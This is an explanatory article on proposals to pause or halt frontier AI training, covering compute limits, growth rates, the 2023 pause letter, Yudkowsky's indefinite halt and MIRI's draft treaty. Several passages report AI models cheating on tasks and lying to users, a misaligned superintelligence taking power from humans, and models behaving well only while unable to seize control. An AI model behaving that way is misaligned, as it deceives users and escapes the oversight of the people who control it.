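# Indefinite AI Halts and Temporary or Conditional Pauses

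## What a stop on AI training is, and the choices it involves

A stop on AI training is a promise, law or treaty under which developers stop building AI systems more powerful than some limit. Most proposals would let people keep using existing products, such as today's chatbots, while work on more capable successors stopped. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, staff of the AI companies have proposed stops ranging from a six-month pause among companies to a worldwide treaty that might last decades. People tend to call all of these "pauses", but forecasters and activists who debated the idea online in September 2023 could not agree on what the word meant, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of that debate.

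### Training, and why limits count operations

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. During training, computers run the model on data, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers begin with pre-training on large general datasets, then use post-training to fit the model to particular tasks and ways of behaving.

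A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at the time. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses a stricter working definition under which a model counts as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,700 times as much as GPT-3.

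*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why a regulator might limit the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer can estimate the FLOP in advance, and large totals need hardware that is hard to hide. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that rate, they would take a thousand years to reach Grok 4's total. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 64,000 H100s and a building with enough power to run them.

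FLOP is still only a proxy for danger. An article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A FLOP limit between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.

### The two sources of progress

Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute, or by getting more out of each operation through better algorithms and data. The two gains multiply, so if compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency triples, a developer ends the year with the equivalent of fifteen times the compute it started with.

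Growth in compute is the better measured of the two. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about 4.1 times a year since 2010, and it recommended "4 to 5 times a year" as a summary for both notable and frontier models. Its researchers checked the figure by projecting forward from GPT-3. At 4 times a year, the largest model would have used 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and at 5 times a year it would have used 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 is between the two. The pace has held since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Companies are running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones, and the cost of training is growing 3.5 times a year.

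The rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given score had fallen. The paper estimates that it halved about every eight months, which is slightly under 3 times a year. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year.

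Newer work has mostly widened that range. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3 times a year, but it measures the falling price of running open models, corrected for cheaper hardware, so it bears more on the cost of using a model than on the cost of training one. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, has since raised his own guess. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he estimates about 10 times a year when post-training and better data are included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its higher figure by tracking the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability. That figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and Ho warns that this kind of estimate, which fits lines through a handful of models, has sometimes produced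 absurd results. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year."

Uncertainty about how fast algorithmic efficiency grows matters a great deal for a long stop. Suppose a government fixes a FLOP limit for five years. If efficiency triples every year, a developer at the limit could end the period by training a model that would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, the multiple is 100,000. Because these gains weaken a fixed limit, some proposals restrict research on algorithms as well as training.

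Some evidence suggests that a cap on compute would also hold back a good part of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from older LSTM networks to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage also grew with compute, from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to figures cited by Epoch AI. But these experiments were tiny by modern standards, and applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating across roughly five orders of magnitude.

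### The worry behind the proposals

Most advocates of a long stop fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align such a system, which means getting it to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Training shapes a model's behaviour without letting engineers inspect or set its goals, and current models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. A misaligned superintelligence might take power from humans permanently, and might kill them, either to stop them building a rival or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Experts differ widely on how likely this is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book Scher and colleagues cite, expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods similar to today's. In Forecasting Research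 Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These estimates exclude futures in which people survive but lose control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the International AI Safety Report also found that views on loss of control vary widely.

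### Five choices and five kinds of stop

Anyone who drafts a stop has to settle what it covers, what triggers it, who enforces it, what ends it, and what happens if nobody decides anything.

A halt can cover few or many activities. David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) describes wide agreement that a moratorium would not withdraw current systems or forbid academic research on them. Drafters may stop only training above a FLOP limit, or they may also stop algorithmic research or restrict release. A ban on release is weaker than it sounds, since a company can still build a model and keep it to itself.

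The trigger is the event that starts the stop. It may be the signing of the agreement or a later event. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for frontier developers, the trigger is a test that reveals dangerous capabilities. The enforcer may be the company itself, a national government or a group of states, and this choice limits how much time a stop can gain. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

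The exit condition is what must be true, or what somebody must decide, before development may resume. It may be a date, a finding about safety or a vote. The default rule sets what happens if no decision is made, and so determines which side must persuade governments to act. If a pause lapses on 1 July unless governments renew it, the people who want more time must persuade them by the end of June, whereas if it continues by default, the people who want to resume must persuade them to lift it. The MIRI draft takes the second approach, since its restrictions stay in place unless the United States and China both agree to change them.

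Trigger, exit condition and default rule are enough to separate five kinds of stop. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of stop | What starts it | What ends it | If nobody decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length pause | Its adoption | A date set in advance | Development resumes on that date | "No training above 10²⁶ FLOP until 1 January 2028." |
| Conditional pause | A named event | Whatever its drafters specify | Development continues until the event occurs | "If a model can disable a power grid unaided, its developer stops training for a year." |
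| Open-ended pause | Its adoption | A named condition | The stop continues until someone meets the condition | "No training above 10²⁶ FLOP until a developer proves to the regulator that its next model is safe." |
| Indefinite halt | Its adoption | A later decision to lift it | The stop continues | "Members forbid training above 10²⁵ FLOP until they vote to allow it." |
| Permanent ban | Its adoption | Nothing, short of repeal | The stop continues | "No one may ever build a superintelligence." |

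Real proposals can fit more than one of these rows. "Conditional" describes how a stop begins and doesn't specify how it ends, so a conditional pause can also have a fixed length. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause" of this sort, in which developers wait until dangerous AI is close, then stop for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows.

An open-ended pause and an indefinite halt look alike from day to day because both continue by default, but only the pause has a written condition for ending it. A developer that wants to resume work under a pause can argue that it has met that condition. An indefinite halt has no such test, so development resumes only when the people in charge choose to allow it, on whatever evidence they find persuasive.

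An "indefinite" halt has no agreed end date, but unlike a permanent ban, it can include provisions for ending it. Manheim wanted an indefinite moratorium on each type of dangerous model, and expected safety experts to relax the rules for particular types as they came to agree that those were safe enough. Scher and colleagues contemplate a halt of decades, but also intend it to end, and suggest a years-long record of success in alignment research as one possible reason for lifting it.

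A halt may still last longer or shorter than its text specifies. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to moratoria that began as temporary and became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. Astral Codex Ten reports that most participants instead thought any pause would have to end eventually, because cheaper hardware and better algorithms would some day let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

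All of these proposals are recent. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 a public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support, and MIRI's draft treaty followed in November. On 4 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). This wording is milder than the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Eight days later, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended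 foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which restricted the use of finished systems but not training. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose a restraint that they did not think they could safely adopt alone. As of early December 2026, no government had ordered a general stop to frontier training.

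## The six-month pause letter and why halt advocates found it too short

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the first proposal for a stop to reach a wide public. The open letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures.

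During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent experts would audit the protocols. Researchers would work on making existing systems more accurate, robust and easier to understand. The letter asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

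The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) said the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The institute hoped that companies would use the pause to coordinate and that it would build political will for the remaining work. At a press conference described in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had advised on the letter and signed it, also said that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere".

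The letter is hard to place among the five kinds of stop. It called for a pause of "at least 6 months", which sets a minimum but no end date, while the FAQ described a pause "for 6 months". The institute also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once everyone could be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, which sounds like the exit condition of an open-ended pause. But it did not make resumption depend on meeting that standard or give anyone the job of judging whether it had been met, so a lab could have complied in full and started a larger training run as soon as the six months ended.

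The limit was also loose because the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute suggested a threshold on training compute, saying that most researchers considered compute a good proxy for power.

### What followed

No lab paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he was describing its schedule rather than agreeing to a pause.

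Governments were more responsive. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, and polls that showed public concern. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said there had been plenty of talk and "lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws. The institute's requests had changed by then. It wanted governments to register large accumulations of computing power, and to license the deployment of powerful systems only when developers had proved them safe.

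Six months later, in *The Pause Letter*, Anthony Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, reported that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. Regulation had increased by then. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act, but none of these measures stopped a training run.

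It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. When the letter appeared, ChatGPT was four months old and GPT-4 was new, so governments had other reasons to pay attention. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told the Future of Life Institute that he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people would respond. The letter did well by that standard, but it failed to bring about a pause.

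### Yudkowsky's reply

On 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to the letter in TIME. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed. He had not signed, because he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He said he would back a plan for surviving superhuman AI that needed only a six-month moratorium, but that no such plan existed.

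Yudkowsky wanted the moratorium on large training runs to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the compute anyone could use for training and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some people took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied it in a note two days later, saying he meant attacking the data centre even if its owner was a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

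The article is an appeal to the public and doesn't lay out its argument in steps. Put together with MIRI's later writing, the case against a short pause rests on five claims:

1. Making superhuman AI safe may take decades.
2. Nobody can correct the first critical failure.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will be dangerous.
4. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause.
5. Developers who do not join a pause catch up with those who do.

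The argument that six months is too short depends mainly on two claims, that safety will take decades and that there is no second try after a failure. If both are true, six months is far too short whatever one thinks about chips or China. Dangerous training runs are also hard to spot, which is a reason to stop now instead of waiting for a warning. A narrow pause gains less as technology improves and outsiders compete, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a stop that covered chips and every country.

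Even if all five are true, they don't strictly require an *indefinite* halt, because governments could adopt a six-month pause and renew it sixty times. But each pause would expire unless renewed, so its advocates would have to win sixty decisions in a row.

### Whether safety takes decades

In TIME, Yudkowsky noted that researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and guessed from this that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. The comparison does little to support thirty years in particular, because the field was small and its computers were slow for most of those sixty years, and the time one problem took is weak evidence about how long another will take.

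Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short, and they do not commit to a specific length. Because experts disagree so much about how hard alignment is, Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if alignment turned out to be easier. They add that even if alignment proved easy, governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

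The main objection is that AI could do the research. A company could run thousands of copies of a capable model day and night, and perhaps fit decades of human work on alignment into a few months. A short pause at the right moment would then be enough. OpenAI set up a team to automate alignment research but has since disbanded it, and such automation is a focus of Anthropic's alignment researchers. Yudkowsky scorned the plan to have a future AI do "our AI alignment homework", and wrote that hearing of it should make any sensible person panic.

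Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if companies developed it in detail and were much more cautious than they are now. But they doubt that early human-level systems could solve the problem quickly, and a system capable enough to do so would be more dangerous to create. They also question whether the results could be trusted. That would require either that the AIs doing the research were already aligned or that developers could get useful work out of misaligned ones. Both seem unlikely to them at first sight, and they think it would be hard to justify confidence in either.

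METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If AI also doubled the pace of alignment research, thirty years of work would take fifteen. Finishing it in five years would require a sixfold speed-up, and finishing it in six months would require a sixtyfold one.

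AI may also help alignment research less than other research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, explains that developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers, so training can reward correct ones. It is much harder to check whether a model has chosen a good research direction. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to alignment research than most coding is, and nobody can automatically check whether a superintelligence would be safe.

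However, a lot of alignment research is coding and running experiments, and models have become much better at both since 2023. The objection is therefore stronger now than when Yudkowsky dismissed it. It would support a short pause if the pause came when models could do most of the research but were not yet dangerous, which raises the separate question of whether 2023 was too early.

### Whether the first failure would be final

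People have usually made technology safe by studying accidents, finding the fault and changing the design. Yudkowsky argued in TIME that this method fails with superhuman AI, where "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". Developers would have to get it right on the first attempt that mattered, which he considered an extraordinary thing to ask of any science.

Many people who work on AI would dispute that there is a single first attempt. Developers release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and find faults while the models are still too weak to do great harm. Weaker systems cheated on tasks and lied to users first, which is how researchers know that current models do these things. Society can also adapt, for example by fixing vulnerable software before models are good enough to exploit it.

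Scher and colleagues counter that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. A weak model may behave well only because it has no way to seize power, in which case its behaviour would reveal little about a model that could. They also doubt that defences will keep up. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI may be able to attack systems before anyone has secured them. Practice on weak models has not gone especially well either, since users in 2025 could still get round the safeguards of frontier models without much difficulty.

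This disagreement depends on whether misbehaviour in weak systems resembles misbehaviour in strong ones, which nobody can test before strong systems exist. Developers therefore cannot show that lessons from weak systems will carry over, while supporters of a halt have to explain how researchers could learn to align superhuman AI when governments forbid them to build anything close to it. If the hardest problems appear only in advanced models, researchers could spend a thirty-year halt preparing for the wrong problems.

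The claim about failure also does not determine how long a stop should last. If a mistake would be fatal, developers need to be very confident before they go ahead. That might take two years or fifty, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be.

### Whether anyone can see the danger coming

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a lab might "cross critical lines without noticing". Scher and colleagues likewise say that the field cannot reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, and conclude that governments should set a low limit now.

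AI progress is more predictable than this suggests, at least on average. METR measures it with a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made in January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. She predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. By March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The tasks were new and harder, so the comparison is rough, but Cotra's original forecast looks good.

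The same episode shows why a good forecast of the average might not help a regulator. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after the previous model and more than doubled its horizon. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even after testing it, METR could not be sure whether it could handle less than a day's work or more than a week's. A regulator deciding on one training run needs to know what that particular model will be able to do, including whether it could do something like design a pathogen, and the average trend does not show this.

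A developer could reply that prediction is unnecessary because it can train the model, test it, and stop if the tests reveal a danger. Conditional pauses rest on this idea. Aguirre complained in 2024 that even the careful companies planned to keep experimenting until their systems were plainly dangerous, and compared this to braking when the front wheels are already over a cliff. Scher and colleagues argue that before a dangerous model exists, a government has to watch only the computers that could train one. Afterward, it also has to control the computers that could *run* it, which requires far more intrusive inspection.

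Experience since 2023 counts against the letter's specific limit. Grok 4 took about 25 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimates, and no catastrophe on the scale Yudkowsky feared has followed. A limit at GPT-4's level would have forbidden every larger model trained in between. Supporters of a halt can fairly answer that a run of safe models doesn't show where the dangerous ones begin, but they could say the same in defense of any limit, however low, so the answer doesn't help a government choose one. The government would have to weigh what it gives up by stopping early against the danger of continuing, without knowing how much compute makes a model dangerous.

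### What builds up during a pause

If a pause stops only large training runs, factories keep making chips, companies keep building data centres, and researchers keep improving algorithms through small experiments. When the pause ends, developers can use everything that accumulated during it.

The size of the accumulation depends on the growth rates from the previous section: 4 to 5 times a year for training compute and about 3 times a year for algorithmic efficiency. Together they raise effective compute, meaning the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old algorithms, 12 to 15 times a year. Half a year's growth is the square root of a year's:

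√(4 × 3) ≈ 3.5 and √(5 × 3) ≈ 3.9

So the first large training run after a six-month pause could use about 3.5 to 3.9 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Other assumptions give different results:

| Growth of training compute per year | Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Effective compute after six months | Effective compute after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 3.5 times | 144 times |
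| 5 times | 3 times | 3.9 times | 225 times |
| 5 times | 10 times | 7.1 times | 2,500 times |
| None | 3 times | 1.7 times | 9 times |

The 10-times-a-year row uses Anson Ho's newer guess about algorithmic efficiency. The last row shows what would happen if governments also froze the compute available for training.

Yudkowsky and MIRI conclude from calculations like these that a stop must cover more than training runs. This is why the compute cap Yudkowsky proposed in TIME falls over time. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because otherwise the cluster inspectors must look for would shrink by a factor of three each year, until ordinary computers could do the training.

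Critics of pauses use the same arithmetic to argue against pausing at all. They call the accumulated chips and algorithms an "overhang". Without a pause, they argue, developers would have made the same 3.9-fold increase in several smaller steps, releasing models along the way and giving researchers, companies and governments time to react to each one. After a pause, a developer could make the whole increase at once, just when everyone is racing to make up for lost time.

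After a six-month pause, the jump would not be very large. At 3.9 times, it would be well short of the earlier gap between generations, since GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, even before counting better algorithms. Governments could also restore the intermediate steps by raising the limit in stages when the pause ended. The objection is stronger against a long stop that does not restrict chips or algorithms, because the jump would be 144 to 225 times after two years and roughly 1,700 to 3,400 times after three. An indefinite halt that only capped training runs would therefore be the worst case, and its supporters need controls on chips and research to answer the objection.

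The figures in the table may be too high. Training compute has grown partly because companies ran their chips for longer, and gains from longer runs don't accumulate during a pause. A company that cannot train new models might also buy fewer chips. Algorithmic progress might slow if training runs could not grow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers such a slowdown possible but takes METR's failure to find any bottleneck at Anthropic as evidence against it.

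The figures may instead be too low, because existing models could keep doing research during a pause on training. In 2023 this hardly mattered. If AI now doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency improved ninefold in a year instead of threefold, a six-month pause would end with 6 to 6.7 times the effective compute. Scher and colleagues gave this as a reason not to wait, since better algorithms can make up for limits on hardware once AI can do much of AI research.

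Six months can also be measured by growth in the time horizon, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR (2026) reports that, under the trend it first published in 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, six months multiplied it by about 1.8. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which multiplies it by 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. If a pause holds back all of that progress, six months now holds back as much as nearly a year would have under the older trend, and the possible jump when the pause ends is correspondingly larger.

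Work inside the companies may not have changed as much as benchmark results have. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their models complete for staff. For tasks that models finish 80% of the time, the projected length is 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, which much real work lacks, so the 3.2-fold gain is best taken as the gain on tasks like the benchmark's.

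### How fast outsiders catch up

When asked in 2023 whether other countries would pull ahead during the pause, the Future of Life Institute answered that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expected the next developer to catch up "in a couple of years".

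By late 2026 the Chinese developers were probably closer. Most recent measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. This comparison is useful here because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of leading models on 3 December and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but a US pause would bind Amazon as well.

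Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from METR's task-length data. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, six to seven months behind.

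If the general gap is about three months and only American companies paused for six, a Chinese company that kept up its pace would catch up halfway through the pause and be about three months ahead at the end. With the cybersecurity gap, it would only just catch up by the end. The institute's 2023 reassurance no longer holds for a pause by the United States alone, though the letter did ask all key actors to take part.

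The real gap could be longer than any of these figures. Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The followers might also slow down once the leaders stopped, if they have been learning from the leaders' products and published methods. The estimate of a couple of years with China inside the agreement depends on how far the United States and China are ahead of everyone else, so comparisons of American and Chinese models cannot test it.

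An opponent of all pauses can turn the catch-up argument against halt advocates. If outsiders would overtake during a six-month pause, they would get much further ahead during a thirty-year one. Halt advocates agree and say this is why the halt must be worldwide. They also deny that the outsider would gain much by winning. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that superhuman AI "can have no true owner", since it would kill people in the country that built it as readily as anyone else. A rival that reached today's frontier would also still have to build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long that would take.

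How much a government worries about losing its lead will therefore depend on what it believes about alignment. If it expects the first superintelligence to escape everyone's control, a rival's lead is dangerous but wouldn't benefit the rival. If it thinks a careful developer could keep control, pausing and losing the lead to a less careful one could be worse than not pausing. Stopping together with China would remove the nearest rival and, on MIRI's estimate, provide about two more years for alignment work. Yudkowsky thought that work could take thirty years, so the halt he wanted would also have to bind countries that had never agreed to it.

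## A treaty halt of unlimited duration

In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt, but he did not work out who would run it or how it might end. In November 2025 Scher and other colleagues of his at MIRI released a proposed treaty that covers both, with notes on the reasoning behind each of its fifteen articles and on older treaties that did something similar. It would stop all work that extends the general capabilities of AI, while letting people keep using existing models.

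Under Article I, members may not build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, they must also prevent work that brings it materially closer. Under the draft, an AI counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a finished system for that, so the later articles regulate what inspectors can check beforehand, mainly computing operations and chips. Anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say the model is for.

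### The limits on training

The rules for a training run depend on its size. Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the training code, the data and the expected FLOP, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical staff can ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model's abilities worry them. The treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the technical staff could grant exemptions for things like medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

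The treaty sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate it. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them, but they can stop a company from doing a large amount of further training on one.

The table compares the 10²⁴ limit with four existing models. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is MIRI's, and the others are the Epoch AI estimates given earlier.

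| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Could a developer train it under the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Yes, with approval |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | No, 20 times the limit |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | No, 3 times the limit |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | No, 500 times the limit |

The drafters describe their limit as "slightly below" the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, and give DeepSeek-V3 as the example. "Slightly" understates the gap for Grok 4, which was far above the limit. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, by 2025.

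In another way, the limit is looser than the table suggests, because developers now get more out of each operation. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it rose about 19-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the draft's publication in November 2025. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025 would then have matched a run of nearly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at March 2023 efficiency, about the amount used to train GPT-4. So a developer with approval could have trained a rough equivalent of the original GPT-4, but nothing close to the leading models of 2025. The drafters set the limit low partly as a buffer against further efficiency gains.

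### Chips and research

To enforce a FLOP limit, governments need to know where the chips are. Members would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and house it at a declared site that inspectors can visit. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab might have. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers do. Members would update their lists of clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

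Inspectors would check that the chips at declared sites were running existing models or doing other permitted work. They might use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun a sample of the work to check the operator's description of it. They could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, since training on many chips requires far more communication than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

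Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories worldwide produced nearly all the processors that matter. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries a reason to join. MIRI answered the objection that outsiders would carry on by arguing that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud computing could detect and deter them.

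The treaty would also restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of manufacturing them. The treaty's technical staff would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Researchers could still build AI for a particular purpose, such as finding drugs or modelling the climate, as long as the work did not advance general capabilities.

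The drafters included these restrictions because they worry about sudden jumps in algorithms as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention, or a different approach to AI that needed far fewer chips, could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

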